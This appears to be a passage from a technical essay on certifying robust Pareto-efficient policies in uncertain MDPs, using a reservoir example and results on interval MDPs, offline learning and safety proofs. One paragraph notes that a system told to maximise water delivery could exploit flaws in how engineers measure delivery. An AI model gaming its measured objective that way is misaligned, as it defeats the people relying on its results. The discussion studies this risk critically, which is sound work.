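| x = 1 | (5, 3) | (3, 3) | (3, 5) |

Any x above 0 gives (4 − x, 4 − x) in scenario 2. This outcome doesn't dominate any outcome of x = 0, because every outcome of x = 0 gives at least one party 4. So x = 0 is set-based efficient.

But every strictly increasing concave score ranks x = 1 above x = 0. The lowest-scoring outcome of x = 1 is (3, 3), since the other two are at least as good for both parties. It scores higher than (2.5, 2.5), the midpoint of the x = 0 outcomes (4, 1) and (1, 4). By concavity, the midpoint scores at least as high as the lower-scoring of those two outcomes, so the lowest score of x = 1 is higher than the lowest score of x = 0.

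Hull-based efficiency excludes x = 0 for the same reason. Every hull-based efficient solution is optimal under some strictly increasing concave score. Bokrantz and Fredriksson also proved, under a technical condition, that no wider class of set-based efficient solutions has this property.

Weighted sums miss even more. In an ordinary convex problem with one scenario, every efficient solution comes first under some weights. This fails with several scenarios, as another of their examples shows. Here each cost is subtracted from 6, and the planner may also choose any blend of the three solutions:

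| Solution | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | (6, 0) | (6, 3) | (3.5, 3) |
| u₂ | (3, 3.5) | (3, 6) | (0, 6) |
| u₃ | (4, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 4) |

If the weights add up to 1, the lowest score of u₃ is always 2. If party 1 has at least half the weight, u₁ never scores below 3, and otherwise u₂ never scores below 3. So no weights put u₃ first, although it is hull-based efficient. Ranking by the worse-off party's lowest value does find u₃, because that value is 2 for u₃ and 0 for u₁ and u₂.

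A policy that ranks first under some set of positive weights is therefore robustly efficient, but a robustly efficient policy may not rank first under any weights. A planner who searches only by weights will never find solutions like u₃, which cautious parties might prefer.

### The choice of score in proton therapy

Because the score determines which robust solutions a planner finds, Bokrantz and Fredriksson tested how much it matters in their proton therapy problem. The plan sets how long the beam stays at each of 24,612 combinations of position and energy. One penalty measures how far the tumour's dose departs from the prescribed dose, and the other measures the dose to the rectum and, at one hundredth of the weight, to other tissue.

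They combined the two penalties with a p-norm. This raises each penalty to the power p, multiplies the result by the penalty's weight, averages the two products and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is a weighted average. As p grows, the larger penalty counts for more, and in the limit the method protects each objective against its own worst scenario, as the point-based definition does. They minimised the worst case over the 27 patient positions for p = 1, 2 and 10 and for a range of weights.

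The plans for p = 1 did poorly on at most one objective in any scenario. The plans for p = 2, and especially p = 10, did poorly on both objectives in some scenarios, but each objective's separate worst case was slightly better.

For equal weights, the paper compares the doses from the plans for p = 1 and p = 10 in three scenarios. Both plans covered the tumour when the patient was in the right position, and both underdosed it after one diagonal shift. After the opposite shift, only the plan for p = 1 covered the tumour. With p = 10, improving the tumour's coverage in one scenario beyond what it gets in its worst scenario barely improves the objective, even when better coverage would not harm the rectum. The plan for p = 1 put a high dose on the front side of the tumour, where no shift in the set could move it into the rectum.

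The paper covers one patient and one pair of objectives, and does not claim to have explored all the robust plans. The reservoir example behaves the same way, though. With equal weights and a penalty of 10 minus each party's value, p = 1 and p = 2 select D, while p = 10 selects C. With p = 1, the planner can accept D because the two parties never do badly in the same model. With one scenario and a convex problem, every p can reach all the efficient solutions if the planner varies the weights, so the choice of p matters far less.

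### When the models differ only in rewards

For sequential decisions, the difficulty depends on what the models disagree about. If they share their transition probabilities, a policy visits each state and takes each action there with the same frequency in every model, and its value in each model is linear in those frequencies. Grand-Clément proves that the achievable lists of values, with one entry per model, then form a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners come from policies that use only the current state and never randomise. Every efficient list maximises a weighted sum of the values for some positive weights.

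The same result holds when each party-model pair has its own entry, so weights can certify every multi-scenario efficient policy. In the reservoir example, suppose the town in M1 has weight 3 and each of the other three entries has weight 1. B and D score 30, C 26, A 24 and S 20. B, D and every lottery between them are therefore multi-scenario efficient, even if the parties may randomise. In an MDP, the weighted problem is an ordinary MDP whose reward is the weighted sum of the rewards, so the certificate of Baier and colleagues applies without change.

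Worst-case scores need more care when the parties can randomise, because a lottery's lowest score over several models can be higher than the lowest score of every policy in it. This cannot happen with a single model, where no lottery can outscore the best policy. With weights (0.9, 0.1), B and D have lowest scores of 2.4 and 3.6. A fair coin toss between them scores 5.1 in M0 and 5.4 in M1, so its lowest score is 5.1, compared with 4 for C.

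Finding the best lottery is a linear programme if U is a finite list of reward models. The planner maximises a number t, subject to the constraint that t is at most the policy's weighted score under each model.

Grand-Clément also proves a duality result that supplies a certificate. If the set of possible rewards is convex, closed and bounded, it contains a reward function under which no policy scores more than the best achievable worst-case score. For the weights (0.9, 0.1), this reward function is the average of M0 and M1 with weight 2/3 on M0. In that average model, B and D score 5.2 and the other policies score less, so no lottery can score more than 5.2 in both M0 and M1. The lottery with probability 8/15 on B and 7/15 on D scores 5.2 in both, so it has the highest possible worst-case score. The weights and the average model are enough to prove this.

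These results assume that the parties don't learn the rewards over time. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 each month and the other gives 0, but the decision maker doesn't know which. With γ = 0.9, tossing a coin every month guarantees an expected discounted total of 5. A decision maker who sees the rewards can toss a coin in the first month and then always take the action that gives 1, which raises the guarantee to 9.5. If every mixture of the two reward functions is also possible, seeing the rewards doesn't raise the guarantee above 5.

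### When the transition probabilities differ

Learning matters much more if the models have different transition probabilities, because every policy can observe the states. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the decision maker repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a good state with a reward of 1, the other always leads to a bad state with no reward, and both states lead back to the start. The two models differ in which action leads to the good state.

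With γ = 0.9, the best policy that looks only at the current state chooses its action by coin toss each time and is worth 2.37 in both models. A policy that tosses a coin only for its first action, observes the result and then always takes the correct action is worth 4.29. The best robust policy may therefore need memory, whereas an ordinary MDP with one reward has an optimal policy that needs none.

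The usual certificate also fails for this reason. The certificate of Baier and colleagues gives each state one number, which bounds the score that any policy can still achieve from there. With two transition models, that bound also depends on what the operators have learned so far, so the certificate would need a number for each combination of water level and state of knowledge.

Finding the policy is also hard. Grand-Clément reports that maximising the plain average of a policy's returns in two models is NP-hard if their transition probabilities differ. Even deciding whether a fixed policy's worst-case return falls below a given number can be NP-hard if U is a general convex set of transition probabilities. With a short list of models, a checker can at least evaluate the policy in each one.

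An ordinary MDP has a policy that is optimal for every starting distribution, but an MDP with a general uncertainty set may not. A certificate should therefore specify the starting distribution as well as the models.

### Letting an imaginary opponent choose the probabilities

Researchers usually make the problem manageable by assuming that the uncertainty about each state and action is independent of the rest, and they call such an uncertainty set rectangular. They then imagine an opponent, called nature, that sees the state and the chosen action and picks the worst transition probabilities available for that step.

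An interval MDP has this form. Each transition probability lies in a given interval, and nature may pick any combination of values that add up to 1. For one score with reward r(s, a), the planner can then find the best worst-case value from each state by repeating one update until the numbers stop changing:

x(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over P of Σ_s′ P(s′) x(s′) }

Here P ranges over the probabilities that nature may choose for state s and action a. With intervals, the inner minimum is easy to compute. Nature first gives each next state its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the worst states, up to their upper limits.

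Independence across states is a strong assumption. If the chance of a wet month is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5, the worst case in an interval model can combine a chance of 0.3 when the reservoir is nearly empty with 0.5 when it is about to overflow, even though the chance of rain in a single climate doesn't depend on the reservoir's level.

In the example with the swapped actions, the guarantee is 4.29 if nature must choose one model permanently. It falls to 2.37 if nature can swap the actions again at each visit, and to 0 if nature can make both actions bad at once. A guarantee computed for the larger, rectangular set still holds for the original set, but it may be far too low, and the policy that achieves it may not be the one the parties would want.

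In return, rectangularity gives back a short certificate. It consists of positive weights w_i, an upper bound x(s) for each state, and a lower bound y(s) on what the certified policy π guarantees from each state. The checker tests:

x(s) ≥ Σ_i w_i r_i(s, a) + γ · min over P of Σ_s′ P(s′) x(s′), for every state s and action a

y(s) ≤ Σ_i w_i r_i(s, π(s)) + γ · min over P of Σ_s′ P(s′) y(s′), for every state s

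y(starting state) ≥ x(starting state)

Because the set is rectangular, the probabilities that attain the minimum in each inequality for x together form one ordinary MDP in U. No policy scores more than x at the starting state in that MDP, so no policy can guarantee more. The inequalities for y show that π guarantees at least y, whatever probabilities nature picks from U. If all the tests pass, π has the highest worst-case score, and by the theorem of Bokrantz and Fredriksson it is set-based efficient. For two parties, 20 states and 4 actions, the certificate consists of 42 numbers, and checking it means testing 101 inequalities.

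Sometimes the last test cannot pass exactly. If the uncertainty is shared between the actions available in a state, the best policy may have to randomise with irrational probabilities. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and γ = 1/2 in which the optimal probability is √3 − 1 (about 0.732), although every input is rational. A certificate written in rational numbers can then only prove that the policy is within some small amount of the best.

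### Computing a robust Pareto curve

Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes*, study which lists of values a policy can guarantee to all parties under every choice by nature. The best of these lists form the robust Pareto curve. This is the point-based definition applied to interval MDPs, because each party's guarantee is its own lowest value.

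The smallest example has one decision between two actions. Action a gives a reward of 3 and reaches a target with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, so it guarantees a 1/3 chance. Action b gives a reward of 1 and reaches the target with a probability between 2/5 and 3/5, so it guarantees a 2/5 chance. Randomising between them guarantees the pairs of reward and probability on the straight line from (3, 1/3) to (1, 2/5), and no policy guarantees more than a 2/5 chance of reaching the target.

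For larger models, the algorithm takes a list of targets, one per party, and repeats these steps:

1. Choose weights under which the targets score higher than every list found so far.
2. Find the policy with the highest worst-case weighted score, using updates like the one above.
3. If that score is below the targets' weighted score, report that no policy can guarantee the targets.
4. Otherwise record the list of values that the policy achieves. Stop with success once some average of the recorded lists is at least as good as the targets for every party.

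The paper claims that the procedure is always correct, but its argument assumes that the worst case of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the parties' worst cases. This can fail when different choices by nature are worst for different parties. Suppose an action ends in payoffs (1, 0) or (0, 1), and nature can set the probability of each anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4. Each party is guaranteed an expected payoff of only 1/4. With weights (0.6, 0.4), the weighted sum is lowest when (1, 0) has probability 1/4. The algorithm then records the parties' expected payoffs in that case, (1/4, 3/4), and would wrongly confirm that the second party is guaranteed 3/4.

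Recording each party's own worst case instead would cause the opposite error. In the reservoir with equal weights, D has the highest worst-case score, 6, but its floors are (3, 3), with a weighted score of 3. If the targets were (4, 4), the algorithm would report that no policy can guarantee them, although C does. The error arises because the search uses the set-based criterion, which favours D, to answer the point-based question, whose answer is C. When the models differ only in rewards, a linear programme avoids this error by maximising the weighted sum of numbers t_i, one for each party, where t_i is at most that party's value in every model.

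A checker would catch a false guarantee even if the algorithm did not. For a fixed policy, applying the inequalities for y to one party's rewards at a time proves or refutes each party's floor.

Hahn and colleagues tried the algorithm on two problems, and each run took a few seconds on a laptop. In one, a robot had to reach a target among obstacles while travelling as little as possible. Dividing the map into cells gave 204 states with 4 actions each, and the intervals covered the robot's unknown position within its cell. They computed strategies for three points on the curve:

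| Chance of reaching the target | Expected distance | How the robot behaves |
|---|---|---|
| at least 0.95 | at most 50 | takes a long route through open space |
| at least 0.90 | at most 45 | chooses at random between caution and risk |
| at least 0.66 | at most 25 | goes through a narrow passage |

In 500 simulations of each strategy, the results were consistent with these bounds. But simulations do not show how a strategy would perform under the worst probabilities in the intervals, and this problem has the kind of conflict that breaks the assumption. A crash stops the robot, which lowers its chance of reaching the target but also shortens the distance it travels.

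In the other problem, a visitor crosses a museum of 14 by 14 locations and incurs a penalty for walking into closed exhibitions, from 2 near the entrance to 64 near the exit. One query was for a route with at most 40 steps and a total penalty of at most 70. On the computed curve, the penalty falls as the visitor accepts a longer walk.

### How hard the problem is

Hahn and colleagues proved that deciding whether a policy can guarantee a list of targets in an interval MDP is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes all of NP. The problem is this hard even without uncertainty. If every interval contains a single number, the model is an ordinary MDP, and deciding whether one policy can reach each of several sets of states with certainty in an ordinary MDP was already known to be PSPACE-complete.

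The difficulty comes from tracking which targets the policy has already reached. The paper's method copies each state once for every possible set of reached targets, so ten targets require 1,024 copies of each state. In the basic setting of Baier and colleagues, reaching a target ends the run, so there is nothing to track and finding their certificates takes polynomial time.

The paper reports that its algorithm takes time exponential in the size of the model in the worst case, because the Pareto curve can have exponentially many faces. It leaves open whether the problem is harder than PSPACE.

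### Worst, average and best cases as objectives

*Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters* (Scheftelowitsch, Buchholz and colleagues, 2018) considers one decision maker with one reward and treats a policy's worst, average and best cases as three objectives. Its motivation is that protecting against an unlikely worst case can greatly reduce performance in other situations. The average case is the policy's value in the MDP with average probabilities and rewards.

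With the average taken halfway between M0 and M1, C gives the farmers (4, 4.5, 5) and D gives them (3, 6, 9). For the farmers, D dominates A, B and S, so they would choose between C and D depending on how cautious they are. The ranking needs no weights, but unlike the minmax definitions, it needs a probability distribution over the models.

Scheftelowitsch and colleagues compare policies from every starting state at once, so a model with 400 states has 1,200 objectives, three per state. Their exact algorithm starts from any policy and changes the action in one state at a time, keeping the new policies that are not strictly worse. They prove that it finds every efficient policy in as many rounds as there are states. But in the worst case it must examine every policy, so it is practical only for small models.

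They therefore also wrote a faster heuristic. It starts from the three policies that are best for each objective and explores only from policies that nothing found so far dominates. They compared it with a general-purpose evolutionary algorithm on a queue whose servers can switch off to save energy. The evolutionary algorithm had 1,000 seconds for each problem, and the heuristic took at most 330. In nearly all cases, the heuristic's policies matched or dominated everything the evolutionary algorithm found. The evolutionary algorithm never found a policy that strictly dominated one of the heuristic's, and it performed comparably only in models with at most 20 states.

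For a queue with 30 states, the heuristic found the same policies as the exact algorithm. The paper conjectures that it always does, but without a proof, the heuristic gives only good candidates that a planner would still have to certify.

Both algorithms consider only policies that never randomise, so even the exact algorithm's policies may be inefficient if the decision maker can randomise. For the farmers, a fair coin toss between B and D is worth 5 in M0 and 5.5 in M1. Its worst, average and best cases are 5, 5.25 and 5.5, so it beats C on all three objectives.

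## Why do safety proofs carry over to an uncertain world more easily than optimality proofs?

Suppose the engineers prove two things about policy D for both models in U = {M0, M1}: it gives each party at least 3, and it is efficient. The first is a safety claim, where the specification is the floor of 3. For a policy π, the two kinds of claim are:

Safety: for every model M in U, π meets the specification in M.

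A policy π is efficient if, for every model M in U and every available policy π′, either some party does better under π than under π′ in M, or every party does equally well under both.

Safety claims and Pareto optimality claims both begin with "for every model M in U", so both hold in reality if U contains the true model. A proof of either for one set of models also covers any smaller set. Safety proofs still tend to carry over to an uncertain world more easily because the optimality claim has a second "for every", which ranges over policies.

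### Policies that the parties will not follow

In formal verification, a trace is the record of one run of a system. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that must cross a grid in the fewest possible steps without entering forbidden cells. One trace is enough to tell whether the robot reached the goal and which cells it entered. To tell whether it took the fewest possible steps, a checker has to compare the trace with all the others that reach the goal. Optimality is therefore a hyperproperty, a property of a whole set of traces.

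*On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) reports that verification becomes much harder when a hyperproperty alternates between "for every run" and "there is a run". Optimality has this form because it requires a run at least as good as every other run.

D's floor of 3 is an expected value, so it also depends on many runs, but they are all runs of D, while D's efficiency also depends on runs of policies that the parties will never follow. If the town runs out of water in one month, that is enough to disprove a claim that it never does. No single month under D can show that another policy would have been better for everyone. Finding a policy that dominates D would show that D is not efficient, but D's floor would still hold.

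Some safety specifications do involve alternatives. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Proving that a policy never causes harm could require studying what else might have happened. Engineers can avoid this by proving that no outcome falls below the default level, because then the first condition never holds. A proof of efficiency must still compare the policy with its alternatives.

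### Pessimism helps only one of the proofs

Engineers often cannot model some parts of the world in detail. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask for a world model that covers every effect relevant to the specification and is conservative where feasible. For human behaviour, they suggest that the model allow a set of possible behaviours and that the verifier check the specification for each.

For example, the engineers may be unable to predict how much water the farmers will pump. Their model can allow any amount from zero to the capacity of the pumps. If the town's supply is safe for every amount in that range, it is safe for whatever the farmers actually do. The paper calls this kind of simplified model a sound abstraction, meaning that everything the real system can do has a counterpart in the model. The model may also include things that can't happen. These extra possibilities can prevent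 the engineers from finding a proof of safety, but they can't make such a proof wrong.

Another example shows that efficiency is different. The engineers can send the farmers' water through a pipe, which delivers 70% of it, or through an old canal, which delivers somewhere between 50% and 90%. The town does equally well either way. To prove a floor for the farmers, the engineers can assume the canal delivers 50%, and any floor they prove will hold.

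Under the same pessimistic assumption about the canal, the pipe dominates it, so the engineers can certify the pipe as efficient. But if the canal really delivers 90%, it dominates the pipe and the certificate is wrong. Pessimism about a policy makes it harder to prove that policy safe, but pessimism about its rivals makes it easier to certify it as efficient, even when it isn't. The engineers need an upper bound on what the canal could deliver, which a pessimistic model doesn't provide.

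They could keep the whole range from 50% to 90% and compare the pipe with the canal at its best. This is valid, but the proof then fails because the canal's 90% is higher than the pipe's 70%. In general, an efficiency proof of this kind must show that, for each rival policy, at least one party's low estimate under the certified policy is at least as high as that party's high estimate under the rival. Every simplification widens the estimates for both policies, so a model detailed enough to prove safety may be too crude to prove efficiency.

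Safety and efficiency proofs also differ when a model is accurate only under certain conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest adding a requirement to the specification that the system never leaves the conditions under which the theory is known to be accurate. If the reservoir records cover only levels between 30% and 90%, the engineers can try to prove that the policy keeps the water within those limits, along with the rest of the specification. To prove efficiency, they would have to exclude every rival policy that goes outside the limits, and one of those might be better. They would then have proved only that their policy is efficient among those that stay between 30% and 90%.

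### A threshold can be lowered

The parties can choose how demanding to make a safety specification. The table shows how a floor of 3 and efficiency are affected as the engineers add models introduced earlier. It assumes that M0 and M1 differ only in their rewards.

| Models in U | Policies that give each party at least 3 | Policies efficient in every model |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | A, B, C, D, S | A, B, D |
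| M0, M1 | A, C, D, S | B, D |
| M0, M1 and the model halfway between them | A, C, D, S | D |
| The same three, plus the two that combine one party's values from M0 with the other's from M1 | A, C, D, S | none |
| M0, M1 and the severe drought | none | none |

Adding models can only shorten the list of policies that pass either test. In the fourth row, no policy is efficient in every model, and the parties can adjust only U itself. No policy meets the floor of 3 either, because nobody gets more than 1.1 in the drought. But the parties can lower the floor to 1, and then all five policies pass.

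The lower floor is a weaker guarantee. The wasteful status quo S meets even the floor of 3 in most rows. Safety proofs are easier partly because they prove less, and a threshold that every policy meets doesn't help anyone choose between policies.

A threshold that a policy only just meets is also fragile. C gives each party exactly 4 in M1, so if M1 overestimates C by any amount, the claim "at least 4" may be false. The claim "at least 3" leaves room for an error of up to 1. An efficient policy also has room for error, its stability radius, but the nearest rival determines how large that radius is. If the parties want a number they can adjust, they can settle for claiming that the Pareto gap is small. By the 2δ result, that claim weakens gradually as the errors grow.

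Adding parties can reverse the advantage of safety proofs, because each new party adds a floor that the policy must meet but also makes it harder for another policy to dominate it. With enough parties who want different things, nearly every policy may be efficient while none meets all the floors.

Another reason Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely is to relieve the pressure to optimise. Engineers often replace a complicated idea such as harm with a proxy that is easier to measure. The paper warns that a proxy may track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the proxy. A system told to keep the farmers' supply above a fixed level can stop when it has done so. A system told to deliver as much water as possible can always gain more, including by exploiting flaws in how the engineers measure delivery. For this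 reason, the paper excludes specifications that score the state of the world without an upper limit.

Efficiency formally meets that requirement, because a policy is either efficient or not, but it relieves little of the pressure. A planner who needs a floor of 3 can stop at the first policy that meets it, while a planner who needs an efficient policy has to keep searching until the model contains nothing better. Because of the optimizer's curse, such a search tends to pick policies that the model overvalues.

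### How much data each claim needs

Suppose there are two actions and two parties, and every result is worth between 0 and 1 to each party. The parties have used the first action for years and know that it is worth (0.6, 0.6). Nobody has tried the second, so its value to each party could be anywhere in that range.

The parties can already prove that the first action gives each of them at least 0.5. But they can't prove that its Pareto gap is below 0.4, because the second action might be worth (1, 1). More data about the first action would not change this.

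To narrow the range, they have to try the second action. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, which Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use as their starting point, limits how far the average of n independent trials can be from the true value. With probability at least 1 − α:

error ≤ √( ln(2/α) / (2n) )

To know the value within 0.05 for both parties with 95% confidence, the parties can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each, so α = 0.025. Solving for n gives 877 trials.

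What they can prove then depends on the results. If the averages are (0.5, 0.5), the second action is worth at most 0.55 to each party, so the first action is efficient. If they are (0.62, 0.62), the gap could be as large as 0.07. If they are (0.9, 0.3), the second party would lose by switching, so the first action is efficient no matter how much the first party would gain.

Fewer trials may be enough in cases like the last one, since one party's clear loss rules out domination. Suppose the parties plan 17 trials and look only at the second party's results. If these average 0.3, the parties can conclude from the one-sided version of the inequality, with 95% confidence, that the true value is below 0.6.

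The number of trials needed also grows with the number of alternatives. With 100 untried actions, the same overall confidence takes 1,798 trials of each, or 179,800 in total. The floor for the first action needs no new trials. Even if the parties had to establish it from scratch, 185 trials with averages of 0.6 would be enough to show at least 0.5 for both.

### What offline learning can and cannot prove

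Researchers study the same problem in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy from existing records and cannot run new trials. They measure how well the records cover a policy. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) defines a policy's coverage ratio as the smallest number C such that the policy visits each combination of state and action at most C times as often as the records contain it. For example, if a policy spends 10% of its time making large releases from a full reservoir, but only 1% of the records show such releases, C is at least 10. If none do, C is infinite.

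Under certain assumptions about the functions used for the estimate, Jiang and Xie show that the error in a fixed policy's estimated value is at most proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of records. A ratio C of 10 therefore means that the bound requires ten times as many records for the same accuracy as it would with records of the policy itself. The coverage of other policies doesn't matter. But if the planner picks the policy with the highest estimate, the guarantee depends on the largest ratio among all the policies.

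Covering every policy can be impractical. In one of Jiang and Xie's examples, every sequence of choices leads to a different outcome. With two choices at each of 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 sequences. No matter how the planner collects the records, at least one sequence will make up less than one in a million runs. The problem is easier if different sequences lead to the same states, as different histories of releases can lead to the same water level. A record of one level and one release then helps evaluate many policies.

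Some results seem to contradict the idea that optimality needs data about every alternative. A planner can pick the policy with the highest lower confidence bound, meaning the lowest value consistent with the records, instead of the one with the highest estimate. Jiang and Xie show that this pessimistic planner falls short of the best policy by at most the amount by which the lower bound underestimates that policy's value. So if the records cover the best policy well, the planner does nearly as well as that policy, even if they cover little else. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) calls coverage of one optimal policy arguably the weakest assumption under which a planner can learn the optimal value accurately.

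But this guarantee holds only if the records cover the best policy, and the planner can't tell from the records whether they do. In the two-action example, the pessimistic planner picks the first action, which is the best choice if the second action is worth (0, 0) and a poor one if the second is worth (1, 1). The records are the same in both cases, so the planner can choose an optimal policy without being able to prove that it is optimal.

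*A Tutorial* (2025) describes this as a change of goal, from approximating the optimal policy to doing about as well as the policy that produced the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that pessimistic algorithms avoid regions the data covers poorly, even if the true values there are high.

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove a similar limit for games. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching alone, which is another claim about alternatives. In their example, the first player picks a row and wants a high number, while the second picks a column and wants a low one:

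| | Game 1: b₁ | Game 1: b₂ | Game 2: b₁ | Game 2: b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

The games differ only in the result of a₂ against b₁. The equilibrium is (a₁, b₁) in game 1 and (a₂, b₂) in game 2. If the records contain every combination except (a₂, b₁), no algorithm can tell the games apart, however many records it has. Whatever strategies it recommends, the amounts each player could gain by changing only their own strategy add up to at least 0.25 in at least one of the games.

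Cui and Du conclude that the records must cover every change that one player could make from the equilibrium. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) argues that this is necessary only in the worst case, and that some games need much less coverage. For Pareto efficiency, the planner also has to consider changes that several players make together. If two players have ten actions each, at least one of them keeps to the equilibrium in 19 of the 100 possible combinations.

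Upper bounds can come from physical limits as well as from data. In the two-action example, the parties might know that the second action uses too little water to be worth more than 0.55 to the farmers. That would prove the first action efficient without a single trial. Such limits are especially useful for efficiency proofs because they apply even to policies that nobody has tried.

### Safety proofs weaken over long horizons

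A safety proof covers only what happens while the model is right, and over a long run the model has many chances to be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule. Suppose a policy provably meets a specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

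A safety proof carries over to an uncertain world because it holds if the model is right at every step. If the model is right at each step with probability at least 1 − ε, given that it was right at all earlier steps, the proof holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.905 for 100 steps and 0.37 for 1,000 steps. A bound of 0.95 over 1,000 steps would require an ε of about 0.00005, or one error in 19,500 steps.

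The multiplication assumes that the limit ε still applies when the model has been right at every earlier step. If the engineers know only that the overall chance of an error at each step is at most ε, the guarantee is 1 − nε, which is 0.9 for 100 steps and zero for 1,000.

Both figures are lower bounds, and the true probability may be much higher. A wrong forecast for one month might not matter if the reservoir is half full. The bound is also too low when the uncertain fact never changes. For example, if the engineers prove a policy safe in M0 and there is a 1% chance that M1 is true instead, the risk from that error is at most 1%, however many months the policy runs.

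Discounting helps efficiency proofs because errors far in the future affect only heavily discounted rewards, so they add little to the bound on δ. It doesn't help safety in the same way, because a specification such as "the dam never overflows" gives month 900 the same importance as month 9. But an efficiency proof can fail even if the model is right at every step of the policy that the parties follow, because the model can be wrong about the policies they rejected.

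Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless a verifier approves it again. The shorter period also makes each proof easier. The benefit comes from using new measurements and a corrected model for each proof, and from stopping when no proof is available. Dividing 1,000 steps into ten periods of 100 doesn't improve the guarantee by itself, since 0.905 to the tenth power is again about 0.37.

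Safety proofs that each cover a short period can be joined together if each period ends in a state from which the next can be safe, but efficiency proofs generally can't be joined this way. For example, if the model ends in December, water left in the reservoir has no value in the model, so draining it for the farmers' benefit may be efficient for the year. Doing so every December could leave both parties worse off over ten years than a policy that saves some water.

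*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that safety claims about learned world models state the domain, the threat condition, the horizon and the version of the system tested. For the reservoir, the parties could claim "safe for the next 100 months at levels between 30% and 90%, according to this year's model" and check the claim again when the 100 months end.

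## Which optimality certificates can survive model uncertainty?

The engineers can build a certificate that holds in every model in U from an upper bound on what any other policy could achieve and a lower bound on what their own policy will achieve. The gap between the bounds limits how much more the parties could get from another policy. If the bounds are equal, the engineers' policy is efficient in every model in U.

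### Two bounds that hold in every model

Start with weights w_i, one per party, none of them negative and all adding up to 1. A policy's score in a model is the weighted sum of the parties' values. The certificate for a policy π also contains two numbers for each state s. The number h(s) bounds from above the score that any policy can achieve starting from s, and g(s) bounds from below the score that π achieves starting from s. They must satisfy:

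h(s) ≥ Σ_i w_i r_i(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′), for every state s, every action a and every model in U

g(s) ≤ Σ_i w_i r_i(s, π(s)) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, π(s)) g(s′), for every state s and every model in U

Then, in every model of U, the Pareto gap of π (the largest gain that switching to another policy could give every party at once) is at most h(s0) − g(s0), where s0 is the starting state.

To prove this, pick any model in U and any rival policy π′, which may randomise or use memory. By the first inequality, the expected weighted reward of π′ in the first step, plus γ times the expected value of h at the next state, is at most h(s0). Applying the inequality again at each later state gives, after T steps:

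discounted weighted reward of π′ over T steps + γ^T · E[h(state after T steps)] ≤ h(s0)

The second term vanishes as T grows, so π′ scores at most h(s0). The same steps with the second inequality show that π scores at least g(s0). Switching from π to π′ therefore raises the score by at most h(s0) − g(s0). Because the weights add up to 1, this rise is a weighted average of the parties' gains, so the party that gains least cannot gain more than this. No switch therefore improves every party by more than h(s0) − g(s0).

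If the two bounds are equal and every weight is positive, π is efficient in every model, a property called highly robust efficiency. Scheftelowitsch and colleagues use a similar pair of optimistic and pessimistic equations for one party in an interval MDP. Solving their pessimistic equation gives the policy with the best guarantee, while the one here only evaluates π.

The checker must confirm that the weights are valid, the inequalities hold, and h(s0) − g(s0) is no larger than the gap the engineers claim. If U is a list of models, the checker tests the inequalities in each one. If U is an interval MDP, one test per inequality is enough. The checker uses the worst-case probabilities for g, and for h it uses the best-case ones, which favour the states with the highest h.

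In an interval MDP, this certificate is the same size as the earlier one for worst-case efficiency, which proves only that no other policy has a better guarantee. This certificate assumes the most favourable probabilities for the other policies, so it bounds what any of them could achieve in any model the intervals allow.

Nobody needs to trust the program that found h and g, and it does not have to be exact. If h violates some inequalities by at most η, adding η/(1 − γ) to every h(s) makes them all hold but slightly increases the bound.

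### A certificate small enough to check by hand

The canal that might collapse is a small example. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the engineers know only that the monthly chance of collapse under the risky policy, q, is between 0 and 0.5%. As before, each party gets 1 a month from risky releases until the canal collapses and nothing afterwards, or a guaranteed 0.99 a month from safe releases. The parties get the same rewards, so any weights give the same scores.

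To certify the policy that always chooses safe releases, take h = 100 and g = 99 while the canal is intact, and 0 for both after a collapse. The inequalities for the intact canal are:

- h, risky releases: 100 ≥ 1 + 0.99 × (1 − q) × 100 = 100 − 99q
- h, safe releases: 100 ≥ 0.99 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.99
- g, safe releases: 99 ≤ 0.99 + 0.99 × 99 = 99

All three hold for every q in the range, and after a collapse both sides are 0. The safe policy's Pareto gap is therefore at most 1 in every model. No smaller bound is possible, because if q is 0 the risky policy is better by 1 for both parties.

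For the risky policy, the highest valid g is 66.9, so its certificate is 33.1. Its true gap reaches 32.1 if q is 0.5%. For a model error of this size, the 2δ result with the improved simulation lemma gave a bound of 66 for either policy. The two-sided certificate is tighter because it accounts for where the uncertainty lies.

### What the bounds prove in the reservoir example

In the reservoir example the parties make a single choice, so h is the highest score in the table and g is the lowest score of the certified policy. With weights (0.5, 0.5), D scores 6 in both models and no policy scores higher, so g and h are both 6. This proves that D is efficient in M0 and M1. No lottery can score higher either, so D stays efficient if the parties can randomise.

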